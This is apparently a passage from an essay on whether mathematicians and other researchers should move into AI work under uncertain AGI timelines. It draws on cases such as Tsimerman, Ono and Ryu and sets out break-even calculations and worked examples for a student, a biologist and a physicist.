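Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, called Tsimerman "a very special case" in his blog post *Requiem for a Field?* (2026). Tsimerman had stopped entering competitions as a teenager after a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Woit thinks a Fields medallist is in a similar position, because he could win more awards but already has the most important one. For two years Tsimerman had given up side projects he enjoyed in order to win the medal, so he had less to lose by leaving in July 2026 than a year earlier.

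He may also have expected to enjoy mathematics less. He most loves being the first to solve hard problems, and he has said that many people like him might not want to continue if machines take this away. Woit added that AI makes competing to be first less attractive because it does not follow mathematicians' rules for crediting ideas.

Money probably mattered less, though Woit notes that OpenAI can pay far more than a university. As a graduate student, Tsimerman worked for two investment firms and decided he preferred the freedom of research. That is modest evidence about his motives, because the offers he had then may have been much smaller. He told New Scientist that he still thinks of himself largely as a mathematician and feels a kind of grief as AI solves the old problems. Some colleagues were angry about the move, and one unnamed professor told Coda Story that it was "a dick move".

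A Fields medallist on leave can undo his decision more easily than almost anyone else. If OpenAI disappoints him, or if AI progress stalls, many departments would gladly hire him. The fifth premise is almost certainly true for him, but an untenured mathematician can infer very little from his case.

### Ken Ono and Ernest Ryu

Ken Ono, a professor at the University of Virginia, took leave to become the "founding mathematician" of Axiom Math, a start-up that develops AI for mathematics. He told Quanta Magazine that he saw a rosy future for AI in mathematical research but was deeply concerned about its effects on work and training. Given that view, he more likely joined for the tools and the chance to shape them than because he thought his field was obsolete. He is still working on mathematics, so his change is much smaller than Tsimerman's.

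Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, moved after running his own experiment. In October 2025 he gave ChatGPT a problem from 1983 about Nesterov's method, a fast way of searching for the lowest point of a function. Nobody had proved that the method always settles on the lowest point instead of swinging back and forth around it. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, but Ryu saved the correct steps and fed them back. He proved a simpler case after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

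A few months after sharing the proof, Ryu took leave to join OpenAI. He was impressed by how fast AI was improving and expected it to help with major discoveries within a year. His old subject, optimisation, supplies the methods used to train neural networks, so his pivot penalty was probably small, though a mathematician who studies prime numbers would be making a bigger change of field.

Tsimerman, Ono and Ryu were all able to take leave from permanent posts, and reporters covered them because they were prominent or had done something striking. Their cases don't show how often mathematicians leave, or whether those who do accomplish more than they would have by staying. Finding out would require following people who had similar offers and comparing those who accepted with those who refused. It is also too early to judge results. Of the four Fields medallists of 2026, only Tsimerman announced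 a move to AI. When reporters asked the others about their plans, one said he would continue with differential equations, another wanted to experiment with AI, and the third had no idea.

### The objection to helping AI companies

Many mathematicians object to the terms on which AI companies use their work. In June, a group of them set out their concerns in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It asks mathematicians to disclose when they use AI, take full responsibility for their results, credit the people whose ideas they use and withdraw from harmful work if necessary, but it doesn't ask them to refuse all work with industry.

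One of its arguments bears on the fourth premise. Because computers can check formal proofs without human help, AI companies can generate vast numbers of problems and use the answers to train general-purpose models, some of which are sold for purposes such as warfare and mass surveillance. A mathematician who joins a company to improve mathematics may therefore also make AI more capable at everything else.

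This objection is stronger against jobs like Ono's and Ryu's than against Tsimerman's, at least for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. Tsimerman disagrees with parts of the Declaration himself, according to TOE.

The Declaration also recognises that these jobs appeal to people because universities are short of money, many academic posts are insecure, and companies offer high pay, computing power and interesting problems. For mathematicians less famous than Tsimerman, these reasons may matter more than any forecast about AGI. A postdoc whose contract is about to end might take a job at an AI company even if she expected human mathematicians to remain useful for another century.

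Relations between mathematicians and AI companies got worse in the autumn. In September, 25 Fields medallists said in a joint statement that the two groups' goals were "severely misaligned". After OpenAI released its manuscripts in October, the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. A complete boycott would deprive OpenAI of help in building more powerful models, but it would also keep mathematicians out of its safety team.

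### Mathematicians who expect more work

Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the July congress, and many were optimistic about their own research, at least in the near future. Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal at the same time as Tsimerman, expects people to come up with new theories while AI fills in technical details. He thinks mathematicians will count more of their work as technical detail as AI improves. They have responded to computers this way for decades, no longer regarding long calculations as research and finding harder things to do.

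That history is encouraging, but it depends on people always having harder work that machines can't do. A better argument for staying is that people want to understand mathematics as well as know which statements are true. William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, learned this early in his career. He proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a subject in geometry, but was much less successful at explaining the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians left the subject, and research on it died out.

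AI could do the same to many subjects at once by publishing correct proofs that nobody can follow. If it does, people who can make sense of them will have plenty of work. One mathematician reading ten pages a day would need a century of working days to finish the claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) also calls for mathematicians to connect AI's results with one another and to correct and formalise the existing literature. Litt imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem and a guide to explain each one. He thinks mathematicians would be overjoyed and start asking questions immediately.

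This weakens the third premise as well. By Bostrom's measure, a theorem proved in 2027 is worth little if a machine would have proved it in 2028. But if the machine's proof is unreadable, a clear explanation might still be years away, and a mathematician who supplies one would let people understand the proof that much sooner.

The weakness of this argument is that AI may become good at explaining things too. Litt's library already includes an excellent guide, and Tsimerman thinks AI might surpass people at every mathematical task. Mathematicians could then learn more than ever without contributing anything, and it isn't clear who would pay them to do it. Two people at the congress pointed to a White House report that used AI in mathematics as a case study in its argument for moving money away from "legacy" research institutions.

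Readers of Woit's blog argued about this. John Baez, a mathematical physicist, wrote that mathematics is about understanding the deep patterns in reality, and that if AI becomes better at this, the subject will have moved on rather than died. Another commenter replied that academic mathematics is a competition whether people like it or not, because graduate students and postdocs need publications to win a small number of permanent jobs. Both can be right, because Baez gives a good reason to keep doing mathematics, but young mathematicians who want to do it for a living also need employers who share his view.

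### Students and postdocs

The best evidence about ordinary mathematicians comes from a survey that doctoral students at MIT published on 29 October. The 268 participants, mostly graduate students, came from nearly 60 institutions. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* reports that about 70% thought they had become less likely to stay in mathematics since mid-July, while 9% thought they had become more likely to. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected more difficulty finding an academic post.

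These answers describe expectations, and many of these people may stay. Worried students may also have been more willing to take part. The survey also doesn't show that those who leave will work on AI, since they could go into finance, teaching or ordinary software jobs. It does suggest that fear about careers is widespread among people without a medal or the option of taking leave. For them, the second and third premises seem to matter more than believing they could make AI safer.

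AI also threatens the way students learn. Advisers have traditionally started them on fairly easy research problems, which AI is getting good at solving. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that universities judge young mathematicians less by their papers and more by talks, discussions and oral examinations. This would help students who understand a subject deeply but can't produce papers as fast as AI, though hundreds of departments would need years to change how they hire.

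In Azimuth's *Interview with Micah Zarin* (2026), the interviewer feared that AI would make a mathematical career pointless, and Baez advised going ahead and doing mathematics with AI's help. A student who does this keeps up with AI without leaving the field, and would find it easier to move later. But the advice doesn't remove the risk of finishing a PhD when there are few jobs. A tenured professor who shares Deng's optimism can stay and see whether he is right, but a student who starts a PhD in 2026 will depend on a hiring committee sharing that optimism in 2031.

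## Choosing when the date is unknown

A student who starts a PhD in 2026 has to choose before anyone knows what AI will be able to do in 2031. Waiting for forecasters to agree is unlikely to help. In Forethought's essay on broad timelines, Toby Ord argues that the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is almost here, leaving time for only the most hurried preparations. A researcher therefore has to plan for a range of dates.

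### How much better AI work has to be

Suppose a researcher has 30 working years left. She can stay in her field, or spend r years retraining and then work on AI. She produces nothing useful while retraining. AI overtakes her at a constant yearly rate, h, which is the same in both fields. Once it overtakes her in a field, her work there adds nothing. These assumptions are illustrative.

If she stays, the number of years she can expect to work before AI overtakes her is

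(1 − e^(−30h))/h.

If she switches, she loses the first r years, which leaves

(e^(−hr) − e^(−30h))/h.

With a median of four years and two years of retraining, she can expect 5.7 useful years if she stays and 4.0 if she switches. The switch breaks even if a year of AI work is worth about 1.4 times a year of her present work. The general formula for this ratio is

(1 − e^(−30h))/(e^(−hr) − e^(−30h)).

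So far this counts only what she loses by retraining. Short timelines also make her present work less valuable, because AI would soon find the same results. If she reaches a result ten years before other people would have, she keeps 47.5% of that lead with a median timeline of four years, 76% with 12 years and 93% with 50. Multiplying the ratio by this share compares a year of AI work with what a year of her present work would be worth if AI were never going to overtake her.

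| Retraining | What the ratio counts | Median 4 years | Median 12 years | Median 50 years | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Retraining only | 1.19 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 1 year | Retraining and time gained | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 2 years | Retraining only | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| 2 years | Retraining and time gained | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| 5 years | Retraining only | 2.40 | 1.44 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
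| 5 years | Retraining and time gained | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

If she can retrain in two years, short timelines make switching much easier to justify. With a four-year median, a year of AI work has to be worth only two-thirds as much as a normal year in her old field. If she needs five years to retrain, it has to be worth between 1.09 and 1.20 times as much, whatever the timeline. A shorter timeline lowers the value of her old work, but it also leaves her fewer useful years after training (only 2.4 with a four-year median), and the two effects mostly cancel.

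These results assume that AI work keeps its full value until AI overtakes it. That assumption is more reasonable for an urgent safety method than for long-term theory. If AI work loses value at the same rate as the old work, only the time lost to retraining matters, and short timelines become a reason to stay, even for someone who could switch in a year.

The table also assumes that she will be as productive in AI as in her old field. The pivot penalty suggests that many people won't be. If she achieves half as much, every ratio doubles. With two years of retraining, a year of AI work by someone as good at it as she is at her present work would then have to be worth about 1.3, 1.8 and 2.0 times a normal year of the old work at the three medians. With five years of retraining, it would have to be worth more than twice as much at all three medians.

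Someone who can't choose between the three medians might treat them as equally likely. If she then averages the expected useful years, rather than the ratios, the break-even ratio is 0.94 with two years of retraining and 1.14 with five. These ratios are closer to the long-timeline results than one might expect, because the 50-year case accounts for more than half of the years she could expect to spend working on AI.

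### What the calculation leaves out

The largest omission is how much a year of AI work is worth. The ratios in the table run from 0.57 to 2.40, but people disagree about the value of safety research by far more than that. Someone who accepts the earlier estimate of 38,000 lives saved per safety researcher should probably switch even if it requires a five-year PhD, while someone who thinks safety research is useless shouldn't switch however short the retraining. Timelines affect the decision mainly for people who think AI work and work in their current field are about equally valuable.

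AI work may also be more valuable if AGI comes early, because fewer people would have prepared for it. If a year of AI work were three times as valuable in the four-year case as in the other two cases, the averaged ratio for a two-year switch would fall from 0.94 to 0.77.

The required ratio also depends on how long others would take to find her results, assumed here to be ten years. If several groups are competing for the same result and would reach it two years after her, AI takes away little of her work's value, and a two-year switch needs a ratio of 1.20 at the four-year median. If nobody else would get there for 50 years, the required ratio is only 0.16. But a year of this more original work is worth more to begin with, so AI work must be worth more to reach a given ratio.

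The calculation ignores money, enjoyment, and the chance that work on AI does harm. It assumes people produce nothing while retraining, although doctoral students publish. It also assumes AI will overtake human researchers in both fields on the same date, which is probably wrong for anyone whose research needs a laboratory.

### Plans that take years to pay off

Ord was deciding whether to write another book, and had thought there was no longer time. A book takes about five years to have much effect, counting the time to find a publisher and readers. He gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. It is still better than a project that has immediate results if it would be more than 1.25 times as valuable were AI not to arrive first.

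Ord says people with short timelines may be underrating plans such as completing a PhD or making a major career change. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026), a summary of his July interview, adds that even a 50% loss would be easy to accept for a project with 10 or 100 times the impact.

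Few people get to choose between options that differ by a factor of 100. A researcher who shares Kokotajlo's forecast also has more to lose from a slow project than Ord does. If the median is four years and the yearly chance of AGI is constant, a five-year project has a 58% chance of finishing too late, so it would have to be about 2.4 times as valuable as one that produced results at once.

AI also reduces the expected benefit of a career change more than that of a book. Most of a book's benefit may come soon after people read it, whereas the benefit of five years of retraining comes gradually over the rest of a career. Without AI, 25 useful years would follow the training. With a 12-year median, the expected number is about ten, a loss of 60% rather than Ord's 20%. If the researcher stays in her field, her expected useful years also fall, from 30 to 14. To justify retraining, a year in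 the new field must therefore be worth 1.44 times a year in the old one, up from 1.20 without AI. This makes a long plan harder to justify but doesn't rule it out.

The date that matters may also be earlier than Ord's, because AI could overtake mathematicians at proving theorems years before it transforms the world. A thesis of proofs is therefore more likely to come too late than a book about AI risk.

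Ord supports his argument with two of his own projects. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close, and he now considers the book one of the best things he has done. He also helped start Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined it. These cases show how valuable a long project can be if there is time for it, but they are weak evidence about how much time there is now, because AGI hasn't arrived and so can't yet have made anyone's project pointless.

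80,000 Hours also reports his point that people dread feeling like a "chump" if AI makes years of their work obsolete. A person can feel that way even after a good decision. If a five-year project has an 80% chance of finishing in time and is twice as valuable as the alternative, it is the right choice, even though one in five people who choose it will regret it.

### Which date to plan for

Benjamin Todd described three scenarios to Qureshi. In the fastest, the AI companies are right that they will have an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030. In the middle scenario, the companies have underestimated obstacles such as the limited supply of computing power, and the automated researcher arrives in the early 2030s. In the slowest, today's methods reach their limits and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

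Some people conclude that everyone should act as if the fastest scenario were true. They argue that the world would be least prepared for it, so each person's work would matter most, and that anyone who turned out to be wrong could usually do something else afterwards. Todd partly disagrees. In 80,000 Hours' transcript, he says that someone who has just started college may not have graduated by 2029, but might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much after ten years of rising through government.

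Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2029 or 2034, and that skilled work does three times as much good if it comes in 2029. A student who would be ten times as capable by 2034 should prepare for that date, because her work would be worth about three times as much as in 2029. A professor who would be only 50% more capable by 2034 should prepare for 2029, when his work would be worth twice as much. Todd likewise says that younger people should usually aim at the middle scenario, while established people, who have less to gain from further preparation, can concentrate on the fastest.

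The best year to aim for is the one with the highest product of a person's ability, the value of each person's help and the chance that AGI arrives that year, so a person needs rough estimates of all three. Todd says it is the year in which the person's rising ability crosses the falling value of each person's help, but these are measured in different units, so their curves can cross anywhere. This correction doesn't change his advice.

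Anyone who aims at the 2030s should also choose skills that will still be useful then. Ord points out in the Forethought essay that nine years before he wrote it, large language models didn't exist. By 2035 different companies may lead the industry, perhaps because an investment bubble has burst, and governments may be willing to regulate AI in ways they won't consider today. A botanist who starts a long retraining now would therefore do better to learn statistics and experimental design than one company's tools. Ord also advises people who take longer timelines seriously to spend less time on daily AI news.

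### Whether shared risk favours boldness

Sohl-Dickstein thinks people often choose work that excites them slightly less because it seems more certain to succeed. He argues that if AI may be able to do everything they do, every choice carries some minimum risk, so they should go for whatever they most want and whatever has the greatest upside.

This doesn't follow if AI threatens every option equally. Suppose a secure career has a 90% chance of working out and a bold one has a 40% chance. If AI would ruin either career half the time, the chances fall to 45% and 20%. The secure career is still more than twice as likely to work out, and anyone who preferred it before should still prefer it. Decision theorists call this the sure-thing principle. An event that would lead to the same result whatever a person chose gives that person no reason to prefer one option over another.

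His argument is much stronger if AI threatens the secure career more than the bold one. If AI halves the chance of success in the secure career, to 45%, and leaves the bold one at 40%, the career with the larger reward is usually the better choice. This may well describe a graduate student hoping for a permanent post in ten years, but not a professor who already has tenure.

Sohl-Dickstein also says that people will judge a researcher by the best few projects of a career, so it makes sense to try things that will probably fail but would matter greatly if they worked. This argument depends on having time for several attempts. If each project has a one in ten chance of success, a researcher has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but only a 19% chance in two. Each attempt has the same expected benefit to science in both cases, so someone who cares only about that benefit can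 still gamble. But someone who would be miserable after failing twice has a reason to choose safer projects when time is short.

Two of the questions he asks about projects are useful however long the timeline is: how soon the project will give some sign of whether the idea was good, and how much of the work he could reuse if it failed. Asking the same questions about a career change favours routes that produce real work within months.

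### Waiting for a job that fits

Holden Karnofsky wrote *Jobs that can help with the most important century* on Cold Takes when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He thinks it is bad for people to rush into an AI job that suits them only moderately well. He says they should, if necessary, build skills outside AI-related jobs until they find one that suits them very well.

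Karnofsky's timelines were longer than many people's are now. He thought that AI able to automate science would more likely than not arrive this century, with a chance of more than 10% within about 15 years. His advice still holds up surprisingly well if timelines are short. Waiting two years for a better job takes up as much working time as two years of retraining, so the "retraining only" rows of the table apply. With a four-year median, the better job has to be about 1.4 times as valuable to justify the wait. A five-year wait would be worthwhile for a job 2.4 times as valuable, and 80,000 Hours thinks the right fit can make a tenfold difference.

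The better job may never appear. If the person has an even chance of finding it within two years, and would otherwise take the mediocre one, the better job has to be about 1.8 times as valuable as the mediocre one to justify waiting. But this still overstates what most researchers would lose by waiting, because they can continue their present work in the meantime.

It can be hard to tell in advance whether a job will suit someone. Todd gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, a philosophy student at Oxford who was most interested in the philosophy of mind. She tried several other paths, moved into evidence-based policy and then AI policy, and eventually led the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Todd says she now finds the work very interesting. Her case suggests that a lack of enthusiasm at the start isn't good evidence of a poor fit, though Todd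 chose an example that turned out well.

Karnofsky also advises people to "jog" rather than sprint. He has seen some people conclude that the stakes are so high that they should work all the time and give up holidays, and he believes this damages their health and judgement. He recommends working about as hard as in any other good job. A researcher who exhausts herself in the first year of a switch may lose more time than she gains, even if her median AGI timeline is four years.

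### Hedging alone and together

Someone who tries to cover every timeline by splitting the week equally between urgent safety tests, a long theoretical project and their old field may not be good enough at any of them. According to 80000_Hours, Ord thinks individuals don't each need to hedge against every timeline. Governments and the safety community should make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible one.

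A community can do this because each additional person working on the same scenario adds less than the one before. Suppose 100 people are preparing for AGI, which has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and the benefit of preparing for each case grows with the logarithm of the number of people doing it, as Cotton-Barratt assumed for problems of unknown difficulty. The community should then divide people in proportion to the chances, with 20 preparing for an early arrival and 80 for a later one. If the same progress does twice as much good in the early case, 33 people should prepare for it.

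If 60 of the 100 were already preparing for an early arrival, one more person would do three times as much good by preparing for a later one, even if that person agreed with the others about the chances and the stakes. A newcomer therefore has to consider what everyone else is doing as well as when AGI might arrive.

Ord recommends that governments and universities do more to prepare for early AI, because most of them are doing very little. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have focused too much on early AI, though he admits it is hard to see everything they are doing. Most of the advice on offer is about the next two years, but that alone is not a good reason for a newcomer to give up an unusual opportunity to build an institution over ten years.

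Risks to livelihood are different, because the community doesn't share the loss of one person's salary. A person with a family may reasonably accept slightly less impact for a secure income, while taking large risks on whether the research succeeds. Todd recommends an "ABZ" plan for people facing this much uncertainty, according to SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026). Plan A is the preferred option, plan B is a nearby alternative, and plan Z is a safe fallback if both fail. For a postdoc, these might be an AI safety fellowship, a data science job and a year of teaching.

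Savings are also a hedge against the unknown date. Karnofsky thinks building up the financial, psychological and social ability to change jobs is well worth a lot of effort, since most people would find a late-career change very hard. A researcher who does this loses little if AGI never arrives, and can accept a good offer at short notice.

### Steps a researcher can take back

A researcher can find out whether she is any good at AI work much more easily than she can find out when AGI will arrive. A temporary move lets her test her ability within a year, before giving anything up.

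Suppose a researcher has 20 working years left, and AI will never overtake her, whether she stays in her field or switches to AI. She thinks there is a 40% chance that a year of her work on AI would be worth two years of her present work, and a 60% chance that it would be worth only half a year. Retraining takes a year, after which she will know which of the two is true.

If she stays, she does 20 years' worth of work. If she resigns, she can expect 19 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 20.9, which is hardly better. But if she takes a year's leave and returns if AI turns out to be the worse choice, she can expect 19 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1), or 26.6, so nearly all the benefit comes from being able to go back.

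With the same numbers, a year's leave is therefore worthwhile even if the chance that AI work is better for her is only a little above 5%. Shorter timelines raise this minimum, because the lost year is a larger part of the time she has left. With a four-year median, it is about 20%. A three-month trial lowers it to about 5% again, if three months is long enough to find out which work is better for her. People with short timelines should therefore try to shorten the trial before they decide to skip it.

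Todd thinks people can do a lot in three months. He told 80,000 Hours that he has seen many people change career within months, although it isn't easy. They take a short course to learn the main problems, then choose a broad type of work and talk to people who do it. He suggests asking those people what to do next to be best placed for a particular job in three months. In any spare time, a newcomer can complete a small piece of real work to show employers. There are also fellowships lasting three months, a year or sometimes two.

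If someone could retrain in three months, the break-even ratio at a four-year median would be only 0.50. But Todd accepts that many of the jobs are very competitive. He thinks people who get no offers should spend a year or two learning useful skills wherever they can, or help from their present job by giving money or explaining the issues to others. His advice makes a quick attempt look sensible but doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

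Using AI in one's own field is even easier to reverse. Sohl-Dickstein uses it to develop ideas, criticise his writing and write code, and he no longer makes his own plots. He also finds that directing a model well takes much the same skill as directing a graduate student, because both need a clear task at the right level of detail. A chemist who learns this skill becomes both better at chemistry and more useful to an AI laboratory.

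Using AI has a drawback for people who are still learning. Ord notes that a researcher who gives a four-hour task to AI misses the understanding that comes from doing it. He also expects at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation with today's models, and others that only a specialist would notice. A student should therefore use AI for tasks she has already mastered, not for those she is trying to learn.

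### A first-year PhD student in pure mathematics

A student who has four years of his doctorate left, and who expects to be as capable in AI as in mathematics, would add only one year to his training by starting a five-year PhD in machine learning. If we allow for the time he still needs in either case, the break-even ratios are 0.57, 0.82 and 0.98 at medians of 4, 12 and 50 years. If he could become a useful engineer in two years, they would be 0.33, 0.66 and 0.85. All are below 1, so he has a reason to switch even if he considers the two kinds of work equally valuable and thinks AGI is probably far away.

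He has the best numerical case of the three because he has the least to lose. He is also less likely than a professor to suffer the pivot penalty. But the ratios apply only if somebody will admit or hire him, and he has little to show an employer yet. He should keep his place and stipend while he finds out whether anyone will, perhaps through a three-month summer fellowship.

His department may also let him change topic. A thesis on how neural networks learn, or on proving what a computer program will do, would use much of the same mathematics. If he decides to leave altogether, he should leave early, because starting again sets him back further with each year he completes. With one year of the doctorate left and a 12-year median, the ratio for a new five-year PhD would be 1.02 instead of 0.82.

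If he stays in pure mathematics, he could ask for a supervisor who will let him help choose the questions. Ord told Wiblin that there are infinitely many true mathematical statements, so somebody has to decide which are interesting, though nobody knows how long people will stay better at this than AI.

None of these ratios applies if he studies mathematics mainly because he wants to understand it, though he would still need a plan for earning a living.

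### A mid-career cancer biologist

Now take a cancer biologist with 20 working years left, a laboratory, and several students. Her field depends on experiments on cells and patients, which should delay its overtaking date, so suppose the median date is 12 years away in AI research and 24 in cancer research. To justify switching, a year of AI work has to be worth 1.3 times a normal year of her present work if retraining takes two years, and 1.8 times if it takes five. If she is only half as productive in AI, these figures rise to 2.6 and 3.5.

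The two-year ratio depends heavily on how much experiments protect her work from AI. If AI overtook both fields at a median of 12 years, the ratio would be 0.90. A biologist who only analyses other people's data may be closer to that case, and should use an earlier date for her own work.

Her results may also save lives in the years before AI could have found them. Leaving could delay a treatment and would disrupt her students' work. If she wants to build AI mainly to cure cancer sooner, she can probably do that better in her current field, by using AI to choose which drugs to test and by collecting tissue samples that later systems will need. Todd similarly advises people in global health to consider how AI could help with their work and how it might change the problem.

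She might still think the risk of catastrophe from AI is so great that safety work is worth ten times as much as her research. That would justify switching even if the move were slow and halved her productivity. Before resigning, she should look for safety work that needs a biologist. She could spend a day a week testing whether AI models would help someone make a biological weapon, which takes little retraining and lets her keep her laboratory running. If the work suits her, she could stop taking new students and do more of it as her current ones graduate.

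For a cancer biologist who is unsure about AGI, staying in her field and changing how she works is the better plan. She can reconsider if AI starts to design and interpret experiments as well as her best postdoc.

### A tenured physicist

The last case is a theoretical physicist who writes simulations, already knows most of the mathematics behind machine learning, and could retrain in a year. He has 20 working years left instead of the table's 30, but the ratios for a one-year switch hardly change, at 0.57, 0.83 and 0.99. If he were half as productive in AI, the work would have to be worth 1.14 times his physics for him to break even at a four-year median, and about twice his physics at a 50-year median.

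Tenure makes it easy for him to find out. He can begin with a three-month project alongside his physics, then take a year's leave with the right to return. This suits him better than Sohl-Dickstein's advice to go straight for the greatest upside, because he can try the bold option without resigning and losing his security. He also fits Todd's description of an established person who can concentrate on the fastest scenario, so he should look for work that would be useful within a year or two.

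He should decide beforehand what would persuade him to stay in AI. An offer from a company is weak evidence, since companies may value him for reasons that have little to do with safety. Better evidence would be producing a result that experienced people in the field use, or solving a problem they had wanted to solve and couldn't. If he joins a company to make models more capable, he also needs to believe that it is good for AGI to arrive sooner, which he can't work out from a break-even ratio.

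If the year goes badly, he can return to physics with a working knowledge of machine learning, having lost a year of research. If it goes well, he can ask to extend his leave or move to a part-time post. He can keep his tenure until the university makes him choose. Even if he goes back, he could advise an AI company or serve on its board, which Cold Takes counts among the best ways to help without changing jobs. Few people are asked to do this, but a well-known physicist who has spent a year working on AI is more likely than most to be asked.

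An experimental physicist who runs a laboratory would face a harder decision, because the laboratory may not survive a year without its head. Working on AI one day a week could be a better trial than taking a year away.
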